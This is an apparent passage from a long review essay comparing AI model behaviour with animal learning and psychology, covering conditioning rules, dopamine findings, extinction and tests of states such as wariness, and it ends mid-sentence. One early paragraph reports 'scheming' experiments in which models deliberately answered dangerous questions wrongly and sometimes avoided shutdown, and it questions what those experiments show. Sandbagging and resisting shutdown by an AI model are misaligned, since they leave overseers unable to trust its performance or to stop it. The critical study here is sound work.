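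Herbert Terrace did this count with another chimpanzee, Nim. After watching hours of video, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. They had repeated the mistake made with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's breathing. In his most famous "sentence", Nim used sixteen signs to ask repeatedly for an orange. He could have done this without grammar if he had learned that making many signs eventually brings food.

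Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in experiments on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people do not want. In one, researchers instructed models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did, as would any model that was just following instructions. In other experiments, researchers tell a model both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down, then report that it sometimes avoids shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless version in which a model has to recommend dessert A but also learns that dessert B is better. If it wavers just as much, the original result may be due more to conflicting instructions than to self-preservation. They question what these experiments can show, but do not claim that models never scheme.

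A loosely chosen name can mislead researchers before any experiment begins. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised programmers who called a procedure UNDERSTAND and then credited the program with understanding. He suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. In 2019, Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina asked for similar care with rich psychological terms. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic language is becoming more common in work on language models.

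The opposite mistake is to expect a machine to show an ability in the way a human would. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two forms of this mistake. The first is to assume that failing a test always shows a lack of the ability. An animal that can recognise itself in a mirror may still ignore a mark on its face because it does not care about the mark. Similarly, Hu and Frank asked language models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The models often did worse on this question than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences. Answering the question required judging grammar explicitly, an extra skill that the models did not need in order to follow the grammar.

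Unequal test conditions can distort a comparison between subjects. In one comparison, people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

The second form is to treat any difference in method as proof that the machine lacks the ability. But a network with a general procedure for addition can add even if no human uses that procedure, just as a cash register can add in binary. A network that has memorised a table of sums can't add, because it fails on sums outside the table. Millière and Rathkopf therefore look for generality and flexibility, whether or not the method resembles a human one. They would start the search from human abilities without requiring the machine to match them. An unfamiliar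 method is evidence only against the claim that the machine and humans share an internal process.

Morgan's canon is harder to apply to a language model than to Clever Hans, the horse whose behaviour had an obvious lower explanation. For the purchasing agent, imitating a wary buyer may not be simpler than being wary, because convincing imitation in new situations might require the agent to keep track of everything a wary buyer would notice. Millière and Rathkopf cite the philosopher Cameron Buckner on the futility of fighting one bias with another, and quote Elliott Sober's advice that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". Following that advice means finding an experiment where the two explanations predict different results.

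### Did the history cause the change?

Schulz and Scheuber propose three criteria for claims that a machine's state matches a human psychiatric process, which can also be applied to wariness. The first, the cause criterion, requires evidence that something in the machine changed and that its history caused the change.

Suppose the developers train the purchasing agent in a simulated market. Suppliers without references often take its money and deliver nothing, and the agent's reward falls with each loss. After training, it makes three checks on average before paying an unfamiliar supplier, while a copy without this training makes one. If this difference holds over repeated runs, the training caused it.

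To meet the criterion in full, the developers must also determine what kind of change occurred and whether it persists after a fresh start. The trained agent may have become better at looking up registrations, which would be a change in ability. Or it may only do it more often, which Schulz and Scheuber call a change in disposition. To find out which, the developers could tell both copies to investigate a supplier thoroughly. If both do it equally well, the training has probably changed the agent's disposition.

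The way the history reached the agent also matters. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish three routes: the agent can read a description of the state, experience the consequences of its own actions, or have an experimenter directly alter its weights or internal activity. Olsson and Phelps show why the route could matter even when behaviour looks the same. In their study, some people received a shock after seeing a face, others watched someone else receive one, and a third group was only told that a shock would follow. All three groups sweated when they saw the face clearly. When it appeared too briefly to be consciously seen, the group that had only been told about the shock did not respond.

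### Could anything else explain it?

The alternatives criterion comes from clinical neuropsychology, where a low memory score may reflect poor memory, lack of effort or deliberate failure. Psychologists look for an indicator that can distinguish these explanations. For example, someone who remembers nothing and guesses on 50 two-option questions should get about 25 right. The chance of getting 10 or fewer is about 1 in 84,000. A person who scores that low has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them.

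For a language model, the most important alternative explanation is that it is only giving the response that its training text makes likely for that input. Schulz and Scheuber call this the extrapolation explanation. Suppose the developers skip the simulated market and instead put a story in the prompt about a buyer who loses a fortune to a fraudulent supplier. The number of checks then rises from one to three. The story may have made the agent wary. But cheated buyers in stories usually become careful, so the agent may only have continued the story.

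A forecast test can show whether the experiment distinguishes these possibilities. The developers give the story to at least two language models from other companies and explain what they will count. They ask each model to predict the number of checks for a person who has read the story, and then for a language model that has read it. They repeat the request in several wordings and decide beforehand how close a prediction must be to count as a match. The forecasting models must come from other companies because a copy of the agent would share its weights, so a matching forecast might only be the same model giving the same answer twice.

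Another model cannot forecast what the agent trained in the simulated market will do, because it cannot read what training changed in the agent's weights. The developers can instead use a told copy, which is the agent as it was before training, with its training history added to the prompt as either a record of what happened or a summary. They keep that text in the prompt while they count the copy's checks.

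| Result | What it shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The forecasts predict the rise to three checks | The experiment cannot distinguish wariness from a continuation of the story | The agent may still be wary, since a wary agent would also make three checks |
| The forecasts miss, and the result holds in repeated runs | The result is worth investigating inside the model | The forecasting models may have missed for reasons of their own |
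| The told copy makes three checks | Reading about the history is enough to produce the change | Training may have produced the same change by another process |
| The told copy makes one check | Training did something that this description did not | The change may not be wariness |

A correct forecast leaves the probability of wariness where it was, as a little arithmetic shows:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the agent is wary ÷ probability of the result if it only continues the text)

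Suppose the odds of wariness are 1 to 4 before the experiment, a probability of 20%. If a rise to three checks has a probability of 0.9 under both wariness and text alone, the ratio is 1, so the result is not evidence either way and the odds stay at 1 to 4. If the probability under text alone were 0.3 instead, the ratio would be 3 and the odds would become 3 to 4, or about 43%. But a failed forecast does not by itself show that the probability under text alone is low, because the wording may have confused the forecasting models, or their safety training may have distorted the answer.

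The test using the told copy is the weaker of the two. Reading about a thousand failed purchases may affect a model differently from having its weights adjusted a thousand times, even if the model only continues text. A small model may also be unable to use a long description, so the developers should first check that the told copy can use one on a separate task. Even if it can, the rewards may have strengthened a suspicious persona, and the separate tests described earlier are needed to check for this.

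Neither test is needed if the agent never trained on text. Nor is either needed when an experimenter alters a model's internal activity but keeps the prompt the same, because the text then cannot explain a difference between runs. Such evidence is still rare for language models. Schulz and Scheuber audited published studies of text-trained machines and found that none had run a forecast or a told copy. When they ran a forecast for one well-known anxiety experiment, it predicted the main effects.

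Extrapolation is only one possible explanation. Training can cause general damage to a model, so that it repeats checks because it has lost track of which ones it made. The developers can look for this by testing unrelated skills. Any further training might also make the agent slower to commit to a purchase, in which case a copy trained for just as long in an honest market would change too. If another model counts the checks, people should verify some of its counts. If the test is a questionnaire, its items may not relate to the underlying trait in the machine as they do in people.

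### Which theory does it match?

Even if the agent's extra checks survive all these tests, "wariness" could still refer to more than one process. The agent may have learned to distrust suppliers without references, or losses of any kind may have made it more careful. Both theories predict more checks after a series of frauds, so repeating the original experiment will not distinguish between them.

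The correspondence criterion requires an experiment for which the rival theories predict different results. The developers could train another copy that loses the same sums at the same moments, but to storms that sink its shipments. If the agent has learned distrust, this copy should still make about one check. If losses in general cause the checking, it should make about three. Schulz and Scheuber took this standard from research on learned helplessness, where an intervention in rats' brains distinguished between two theories that had predicted the same behaviour for decades.

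Researchers can intervene on the supposed cause, as with the storms, or on the internal variable thought to carry the state. They can also test the conditions under which the state should appear or disappear. If the developers found an internal estimate of a supplier's honesty, they could hold it at a high value while the agent deals with a supplier without references. The extra checks should then vanish under the distrust theory and remain under the rival theory. The prompt is the same with and without the intervention, so extrapolation from it cannot explain a difference.

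When the state comes from text in the prompt, Schulz and Scheuber also require a forecast for each intervention. A result that matches the theory does not support it if the forecast predicted the same result, but any result that contradicts the theory counts against it. They accept that this rule will sometimes discard a true match, and nobody has measured how often. The problem is worst for familiar human behaviour. If thousands of books describe how cheated people act, the forecasts will predict almost everything a wary agent does, and only interventions inside the model can provide support. Such interventions require parts that researchers can tell apart, which current models rarely have. For now, many claims about language models will remain undecided under this criterion even if they are true. This is frustrating but fair, because the models were trained on descriptions of the behaviour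 they are supposed to show.

A full match would show that the process in the theory is sufficient to produce the behaviour in that machine. Showing that people or rats work the same way would still require evidence from people and rats. If a machine implements the theory correctly and the behaviour does not appear, the theory must be missing something.

### Is the measurement good enough?

These criteria cover little about the quality of the measurement. The developers may have an identical copy and two clear rival theories, but their experiment will fail if the number of checks changes whenever someone rewords the prompt. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, therefore combines psychological testing, which is used to establish what a score means, with causal inference, which is used to establish whether the manipulation changed the score.

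Small changes in wording can reverse a model's apparent preferences. GPT models had appeared to hold human-like moral preferences, such as saving more lives over fewer, but many of these reversed when Oh and Demberg relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Unreliable scores also limit what a network of correlations can show. Reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same thing, and a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. If two wordings of the purchasing task give counts that correlate at only 0.40, even a perfect measure of wariness cannot correlate with the count above √0.40, or about 0.63.

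High reliability is not enough either. A clinical thermometer in boiling water gives the same maximum reading every time, but we learn little about the water from it. Likewise, if an agent always makes three checks, whoever the supplier is, the count is perfectly stable but gives us no information about wariness.

When researchers change one fact in a prompt, a language model may infer that others have changed too, a problem for causal tests that animal researchers do not face in this form. Gui and Toubia told a language model that a product cost $8 instead of $5, intending to change only the price. The model inferred that competitors' prices and other market conditions had also changed, and simulated purchases at first became more likely as the price rose. Explaining the experiment to the model made the results plausible, but Lin warns that such an explanation can change the process under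 study. The purchasing agent might similarly infer from "this supplier has no references" that the supplier is new, foreign or small, so its extra checks could be a response to any of these.

Lin asks for more evidence as the claim becomes stronger. Someone who uses a model to sort customer complaints only needs to know that it sorts them accurately and consistently. Calling the model wary because of a score requires evidence that the score measures wariness. Using the model as a stand-in for human buyers requires comparing it with human data, and using it to learn about the human mind requires evidence about its internal processes.

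He also recommends computational analogs, which are versions of a construct that keep its role in a theory without assuming a human mechanism. For anxiety, he lists more expressions of uncertainty, more negative language and hesitant answers. These are all features of text, so a model that imitates an anxious person would qualify. A more demanding analog would include causes as well as effects. For wariness, it would specify which losses make the agent check more, which suppliers this affects and what experience would end the extra checking.

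## Conditioning and extinction compared with error-correcting updates

Conditioning has an advantage over a construct like wariness because psychologists describe it with an equation almost identical to one engineers use to train networks. In classical conditioning, such as Pavlov's procedure, a bell (the conditioned stimulus, or cue) is followed by food (the unconditioned stimulus, or outcome) whatever the dog does. In operant conditioning, the outcome depends on an action, such as pressing a bar.

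### The Rescorla-Wagner rule and the delta rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how much a cue gains or loses on each trial:

change in V = αβ(λ − total V)

V is the cue's associative strength, which rises as the animal comes to respond to the cue. Total V is the sum of the strengths of all cues present on that trial. λ is the strength that the outcome can support, so the bracketed term measures how far the outcome exceeded what the cues predicted. *A Rescorla-Wagner drift-diffusion model of conditioning and timing* describes α and β as learning rates between 0 and 1, with α for the cue and β for the outcome. A loud bell would have a higher α than a faint one. The strengths of absent cues do not change.

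Gradient descent on squared error leads to the same rule. Imagine a network with one weight for each cue, whose output is the sum of the weights of the cues present. Call that output total V and the correct output λ, and take half the squared error, ½(λ − total V)², as the score to reduce. (The half only removes a factor of 2 from the slope.) If the weight of a cue that is present rises slightly, total V rises by the same amount, so the slope is −(λ − total V). Subtracting the step size times this slope gives

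new weight = old weight + step size × (λ − total V)

Engineers call this the delta rule, and it matches the Rescorla-Wagner rule when the step size equals αβ. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* describes the delta rule as equivalent to linear regression, because after enough trials the weights settle near the least-squares solution. It treats the two rules as closely related rather than identical, since the separate rates for cues and outcomes are extra assumptions. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) quotes Rescorla in 1988 calling the delta rule "virtually identical" to his own.

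### Blocking

The most important part of the rule is that all the cues share one error. Suppose a tone comes before food, the combined rate αβ is 0.2 and λ is 1. The tone gains 0.2 on the first trial and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 on the second. Each trial closes a fifth of the remaining gap to λ, so the tone's strength after n trials is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or about 0.988 after 20 trials.

The experimenter now adds a light, presenting it with the tone before the same food. The remaining error is only about 0.012, and the two cues share it equally, so the light can gain only about 0.006 however many trials follow. Without the tone's earlier training, each cue would have reached 0.5.

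Psychologists call this blocking, and Leon Kamin reported it in rats in the late 1960s. It is evidence against the idea that pairing a cue with food is enough to strengthen the cue. If each cue had its own error, λ minus its own V, the light would reach 0.988 after 20 pairings, just as it would without the tone.

The shared error also implies that cues can lose strength even when food follows every presentation. If the tone and the light are trained separately until each has a strength of 1, then presented together before the usual amount of food, total V is 2, so the error is −1 and both cues fall towards 0.5. Animals do respond less after this treatment, an effect psychologists call overexpectation.

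A network with a single layer of weights must show both effects, because it follows the same equation. In a deeper network, the error at the output still scales every update, so a new cue should gain little once the old cue predicts the outcome. How much it gains is harder to calculate, because the cues may share hidden units (those between input and output) and the new cue may start with some of the old one's strength. An experimenter could measure the gain by comparing a copy of the network trained on both phases with a copy trained on the second phase alone.

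In blocking, the relations between training and response are the same for an animal and a simple network. This does not establish that the same process produces blocking in both, and most of the evidence on that question concerns dopamine.

### Errors within a trial

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a trial as a single event, with no account of when the tone or the food comes. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, calculates an error at every moment:

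error = reward now + γ × (value of the next moment) − (value of this moment)

The value of a moment is the reward the learner expects from then on. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The learner adds a fraction of the error to the value of the current moment, and the target used to compute that error includes the learner's own later estimate.

Suppose a light comes on unpredictably, a tone follows a second later, and juice worth 1 follows the tone. With no discounting and a learning rate of 0.5, the errors develop like this:

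| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the tone | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After long training | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After long training, no juice | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The error moves back from the juice to the earliest cue that predicts it. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that certain dopamine neurons in monkeys behave in much the same way. *Addiction as a disorder of belief* reports that once the monkeys had learned that a cue predicted a reward, the neurons responded to the cue instead of the reward, and fired below their normal rate if the reward did not come. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a closer match in later work, where monkeys did a task with several steps and reward became more probable towards the end. Their dopamine responses closely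 followed the calculated error through the sequence. *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* explains that researchers came to equate the firing rate of these cells with the temporal-difference error.

This was strong evidence that brains and machines might share a process, but later experiments have weakened it. A correlation between firing and error does not show what a burst of dopamine does, so researchers triggered bursts themselves. The three experiments in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* used light to activate dopamine neurons while rats were learning. The cues that came before a burst became associated with the events that followed them, whether those were rewards or worthless cues. The cues did not become valuable themselves, as they should have if a burst adds value to whatever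 came before it.

In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) let rats learn that one neutral cue predicted another before any reward was involved. Dopamine release tracked errors in predicting these neutral cues as well as errors in predicting reward. This extends the idea of a prediction error beyond reward and makes dopamine look a little more like the error of a network that predicts the next item in a sequence, regardless of the item's value.

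The equations have the most difficulty explaining how the time between rewards affects learning. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a short tone. One group waited 60 seconds between trials and had 50 trials a day, while the other waited 600 seconds and had 6. The first group needed an average of 94 trials before they began licking at the tone, and the second needed 8.8. The total time in training did not differ significantly. Dopamine responses to the tone emerged after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. Mice that waited three times as long between electric shocks also learned to freeze in a third as many trials.

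This should not happen under the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a fixed learning rate. At a rate of 0.2, ten trials bring a cue's associative strength to about 0.89 and one trial brings it to 0.2, however long the animal waits between trials. Making the rate proportional to the wait would fix the prediction, but the rule's most important number would then come from outside the theory. Burke and colleagues prefer a model in which animals learn backwards from rewards, with each reward triggering an update about whether the cue came before it. This model explains why animals learn more from each reward when rewards are rarer.

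Other work also gives timing more weight than the number of pairings. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, find that behaviour depends on how much a cue tells the animal about when the reward will come. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, object that earlier temporal-difference models assumed the brain has a ready-made set of timing signals for each stimulus, which would be impractical with many stimuli.

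Gradient descent has no equivalent of the mouse's wait. Whether a computer pauses for a second or a week between two updates, the second update will be the same unless the programmer includes the elapsed time as an input.

The delta rule needs only the cue and the error at the output, and a connection between two neurons might have access to both. To train networks with hidden layers, engineers use backpropagation, which works backwards from the output to calculate how much each earlier weight contributed to the error. García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven (2025), in *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, consider this highly implausible in a brain. They suggest that the brain tries out random variations and strengthens those followed by a favourable general feedback signal. Such a method can approximate the gradient without calculating it, so an animal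 and a network could improve in similar ways by different processes.

A temporal-difference agent certainly computes a reward prediction error, because its programmers wrote one. The doubt is about the animal.

### Responses that come back

In extinction the food stops, so λ drops to 0, the error becomes 0 − V, and the tone loses a fifth of its remaining strength on each trial. After 20 trials, its strength has fallen from 0.988 to about 0.011. Under the rule, the animal has unlearned the association and hardly differs from one that has never heard the tone followed by food.

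Animals differ because their old responses can return after extinction. *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents* lists three ways this happens. In renewal, the response returns when the animal meets the cue outside the place where extinction happened. In reinstatement, it returns after a reminder of the original outcome, such as one mild shock. In spontaneous recovery, it returns with the passage of time alone. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes an experiment by Quirk in which rats stayed in their home cages for between 0 and 14 days after extinction, without meeting the cue again. The longer they waited, the more fear they showed.

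Extinguished operant responses also return. Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026), in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, studied resurgence in people, in which an extinguished action returns when a newer action that replaced it is no longer rewarded. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* reports that actions can return even after punishment. A rat that learns to work for food in one place and is shocked for it in another resumes the action when it is back where it first learned it. The article follows the psychologist Mark Bouton, who treats extinction as new learning that interferes with the original learning and depends heavily on where the extinction happened.

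The delta rule can explain some of this if the place counts as a cue. Suppose a tone has reached a strength of 1 in a white box, while the box itself has a strength of 0. Extinction then takes place in a black box. The total strength must fall from 1 to 0, and the tone and the black box share the loss equally, so the tone ends at 0.5, the black box ends at −0.5, and the rat stops responding. When the rat returns to the white box, the tone still has half its original strength and the black box no longer cancels it, so half the response comes back.

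But this does not explain Quirk's rats, because nothing during their two weeks could have produced an error. The revised rule in *Explaining the Return of Fear* lets the inhibition from extinction fade with time, so the response returns. *The computational nature of memory modification* instead proposes that the animal infers hidden causes of what it observes, each with its own set of weights. If the animal attributes the trials without shock to a new cause, extinction changes the new cause's weights and leaves the old ones mostly unchanged. The weights are still updated by error correction, with a rule very close to Rescorla-Wagner.

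A gradient-trained model could show renewal, and could also show reinstatement if training continues. Time alone could not cause spontaneous recovery, because the weights stay the same between training and use, even if 14 days pass. If the model's old behaviour returned with time, the cause would have to be outside the weights, such as a change in its memory notes or in the prompts people send it.

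### Slow starts and fast learning

An animal that has often heard a tone with nothing following it later takes longer to learn that the tone predicts food, an effect called latent inhibition. The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot produce this effect, because the tone's associative strength starts at 0 and λ is 0 when nothing follows, so the error is 0. After fifty such trials the tone's strength is still 0, and it rises by the usual 0.2 on the first pairing with food.

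*A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* offers a way to extend the rule, by supposing that the animal estimates each weight and is uncertain about the estimate. The learning rate then depends on that uncertainty:

rate = uncertainty about the weight ÷ (uncertainty about the weight + noise in the outcome)

If both quantities start at 1 and the true weight does not drift, the first learning rate is 0.5. Each exposure makes the estimate more certain even when there is no error to correct, and after eight exposures the rate falls to 0.1. Learning about the familiar tone is therefore a fifth as fast as learning about a new one.

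A network may show a similar delay for a different reason. Suppose its output is a × b, where a connects the tone to a hidden unit and b connects that unit to the output. Both weights start at 0.5, and training with no outcome shrinks them to 0.1. When food arrives, the error is 0.99, and the slope for a, which is the error times b, has a size of about 0.1. Without the earlier exposure, the error would be 0.75 and the slope's size about 0.38. The network learns slowly because its weights are small, and no estimate of certainty is involved. Since b also carries signals from other cues that use the same hidden unit, learning about those cues should slow down too. Experimenters can test for this slowdown to tell the two explanations apart.

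The rule also has trouble with fast learning. It can learn in one trial if the learning rate is close to 1, but *Neural Computations Mediating One-Shot Learning in the Human Brain* points out that a constant rate prevents it from switching between slow and rapid learning. Animals seem to switch. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe, 2025) reports that animals often need only a few trials to learn a new rule, and that their performance tends to jump. Gradient descent can need billions of repetitions.

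Language models adapt quickly to examples in a prompt without changing their weights. Durstewitz and colleagues say that animals have no such clear division between changing weights and working out an answer from recent events. A rat that adjusts after one surprising trial may be doing either or both. So it is not obvious which kind of adaptation in a model to compare with the rat's, and comparing it only with weight updates may exaggerate the difference between animals and models.

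### Forgetting, relearning and lost plasticity

A network trained on a new task often loses its ability to do an old one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This is a poor analogue of extinction, because a dog in extinction has evidence that the old relation no longer holds, while a network can forget a task that never appears in the new training because both tasks use the same weights. Engineers reduce forgetting by limiting how far important weights can change, freezing part of the network or mixing old examples into the new training.

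A closer analogue of extinction is further training against a behaviour the network has already learned, such as rewarding a chatbot for refusing requests it used to answer. If the behaviour disappears, it may be gone from the weights or only suppressed. An experimenter can investigate by giving the same training in the behaviour to two copies of the network, one that learned it and then had it trained out, and one that never learned it. If the first copy needs far fewer steps, some of its original learning survived.

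A network with a single weight would show no advantage, because at a rate of 0.2 it takes 11 trials to get from 0 to 0.9, whatever its history. A deep network might well relearn faster, because it can stop responding through changes near the output while keeping the internal features that detect the cue. But fast relearning alone does not show that the original association survived, since those features could have helped the network learn any similar behaviour. The experimenter should therefore train both copies on a second, equally difficult behaviour that uses the same cue. If the first copy is faster only on the original behaviour, the case for suppression is much stronger.

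Testing for renewal needs no further training. After training out a behaviour in English customer-service chats, developers could look for it in another language or in computer code. If it returned, the training would not have removed it from the weights. The rise of the DAN persona after rewards for bad advice is compatible with suppression, but also with the other explanations given earlier.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, ask how much opposing training it takes to undo learned conduct. Their model agent chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, and it learns how often its environment rewards each. An agent that has seen 90 rewards for following the rule and 10 for completing the task follows the rule 90% of the time. If it then enters a setting that rewards only the task, it needs 80 experiences there before it follows the rule only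 half the time. If it had seen 900 and 100 rewards instead, it would need 800. The agent with the shorter history already breaks the rule 36% of the time after 40 experiences.

By contrast, in a learner with a constant rate of 0.2, a 90% tendency drops below half after three opposing experiences, whether the earlier training lasted for a hundred trials or a million. This is because the constant-rate learner overwrites old evidence, whereas the agent that counts keeps it all and adds new evidence to it, somewhat as Bouton's animals add a second lesson to the first. Brennan and colleagues also find that limited memory makes learned behaviour easier to undo. In their experiments with small networks, both the training target and the retention of experience mattered, though they do not claim that deployed language models work in the same way.

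A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which is different from forgetting. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks that each involved telling apart two kinds of image, such as cats and houses. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse, even though the tasks had not become harder. In another experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk on a surface that stayed the same. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps it was failing every time.

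In these networks, many units had become almost permanently inactive and others were redundant. Dohare and colleagues largely solved the problem with a method they call continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random starting values at each step. Keeping the weights small also helped. They conclude that gradient descent needs a random component for learning to continue indefinitely. This suggests that the delta rule is an incomplete account of lifelong learning, even in machines.

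Someone studying conditioning in a network could easily mistake lost plasticity for latent inhibition. If a network has seen a tone 100,000 times without food and then learns slowly about the tone, the number of updates may be the cause. The control is a copy that has had 100,000 updates on something else. If that copy learns about the tone just as slowly, the earlier exposure to the tone is not responsible.

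### Conditioning inside a prompt

Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitMemBench*, tested 17 language models on 300 short items, 100 of them on classical conditioning. In their example, a user asks an assistant three times, in different words, to run diagnostics. Each time, the assistant uses a tool called analyzer_v1 and gets an error message. The same tool works when the user asks for a check of the system status without using the phrase "run diagnostics". After two unrelated questions, about the weather and installing Python, the user asks for diagnostics on a database server. The model passes if it immediately chooses another tool or gives a warning.

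Among the models, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest conditioning score, 69.7%. GPT-5 scored 64% and Claude 4.1 Opus 41.7%, while all five doctoral students who took the test scored 100%. Qin and colleagues conclude that current systems lack mechanisms for turning experience into automatic behaviour. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about newer ones.

The weights stayed fixed throughout, so whatever the models acquired was an in-context change. The error messages were still in the context during the test, and a model could pass by reading them and drawing the obvious conclusion. One of the paper's comparisons supports this reading. Storing the exact pairing of cue and failure in a memory system raised the conditioning score of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 35.7% to 76%, so a written description was enough to produce most of the avoidance the test measured.

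The diagnostics example is also doubtful as a case of classical conditioning. The error comes after the assistant uses a tool, and another tool would presumably have avoided it. Because the outcome depends on an action, the example is closer to operant avoidance. But the model did not take that action, because the researchers had written the assistant's earlier turns and given them to the model as input.

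A low score is hard to interpret too. A model that tries analyzer_v1 on the database server may have failed to learn, or it may have inferred that the tool could work on a different server. To show that the pairing matters, the researchers would need a control conversation with the same requests and the same number of errors, but with the errors following other requests. If the model avoids the tool just as often there, it has learned that the tool is unreliable but has learned nothing about the phrase.

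Qin and colleagues report an average of 17.6% on tasks that require a model to hold back a response and 75% on tasks that require it to prefer an option. They attribute this gap to trouble with "negative reinforcement", but psychologists use that term for strengthening an action by removing something unpleasant. The tasks also differ in more than the sign of the feedback, since avoiding jargon (4%) means changing the writing throughout an answer, while preferring a directory (72%) takes a single choice.

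To test for lasting conditioning, developers could train one copy of a model on cases in which a phrase regularly comes before a failure and another on cases in which the two are unpaired, then test both in a fresh context. They could also test for blocking by training a copy on the phrase followed by the failure before adding a second warning sign. They could run the same sequence in a prompt for comparison, but the results need not agree, because the delta rule describes how weights change and can't be used to predict what a trained model will infer from a prompt.

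### The new associationism

Associationism is the view that brains learn by forming and adjusting links between the things they experience. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a co-author of the work on lost plasticity, rejects one popular comparison between this kind of learning and modern AI. "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature", he said in a 2025 podcast. In supervised learning, a system receives inputs with correct outputs attached, such as photographs labelled "cat". Sutton argued that squirrels learn about the world without going to school.

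Rothschild accepts that Sutton is probably right about labels of this kind, but points out that most labels in modern AI do not come from a teacher. For a language model, the label is the next word in the text. An image generator learns to identify noise that engineers have added to a picture, so they already know the answer. In temporal-difference learning, the target comes partly from the system's own later estimate. A squirrel could get targets in the same way, because the next moment shows whether its last prediction was right.

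Rothschild argues that recasting a problem as prediction is interesting only when it works, which answers the possible objection that any learning counts as "supervised" if the word is used this loosely. Deep networks do not recover Newton's laws from watching objects that obey them, even with plenty of data. It was therefore a discovery that language and chess could both be turned into prediction problems that networks can solve.

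Much of the disagreement with Sutton is about what a label has to contain. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, λ is a target supplied by the world, so classical conditioning counts as supervised learning in Rothschild's sense. Sutton's objection is stronger for actions. A squirrel that jumps and misses the branch can learn from the fall that the jump was bad, but not which jump would have been right. Training that raises the probability of rewarded actions, which the next section discusses, uses this less informative kind of feedback.

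Rothschild concludes from the success of prediction that an old objection to associationism has largely failed. Associationists such as Thorndike and Skinner believed that one or two gradual mechanisms could explain nearly every kind of learning. Critics thought these mechanisms were too weak, and as late as 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers saw "principled reasons" why networks could not explain structured thought. Networks trained by small corrections of error can now write essays, and they can play chess far better than people.

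Eponon and colleagues would disagree, because they hold that nothing in the theory of networks guarantees systematic thought. A network that can represent John loving Mary need not be able to represent Mary loving John, and if it can, that is because of how it was trained. This is a fair point about what the theory guarantees, but the critics had claimed that networks could not learn to be systematic, and a network that does learn this is enough to answer them.

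It is much less clear that animals learn this way. Rothschild leaves that question to experiment and cites the dopamine findings as suggestive evidence that they do. The results on timing and extinction make those findings less suggestive, because mice learned just as much in an hour from a tenth of the pairings and rats kept what extinction should have erased. Rothschild also notes that the successful systems depend on structures associationists never imagined, such as the attention mechanism that lets a language model relate distant words. He does not think their success shows that the mind starts out blank, because a general learning mechanism can work alongside inborn expectations about objects or number.

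He also separates the slow training of a model from what the trained model does, and says that associationist training can produce a model that is not itself associationist. For example, a language model might stop using a faulty tool after reading three error messages. Millions of small corrections during training may have given it this ability, but the equation for those corrections does not describe how it used the messages.

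## Reward, control and learned helplessness

A reward rates what the learner did but does not identify what would have been better. The same is true of a squirrel's fall when it misses a branch. When applied to animals, the word "reward" covers several effects that usually occur together, and a training program reproduces only some of them.

### What reward does in an animal

A rat that gets sugar for pressing a bar presses it more often afterwards. The sight of the sugar also draws the rat towards it, and the taste seems to please the rat. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson call these effects learning, wanting and liking, and argue that partly separate brain systems produce them. Some of their evidence came from rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. These rats would have starved next to their food if nobody had fed them, but they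 still licked their lips when sugar water touched their tongues. Berridge and Robinson take this to mean that the rats liked the sugar without wanting it.

The effects of reward can occur separately, so evidence for one of them in a machine isn't evidence for the others. An agent that repeats rewarded moves has shown only that reward strengthens its responses. Testing whether anything attracts it requires a different experiment, and counting its moves can't show whether anything pleases it.

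### Reward as a multiplier

Engineers use the word "policy" for the probabilities with which an agent chooses its actions. Policy-gradient training, a common way to train language models with rewards, adjusts the weights like this:

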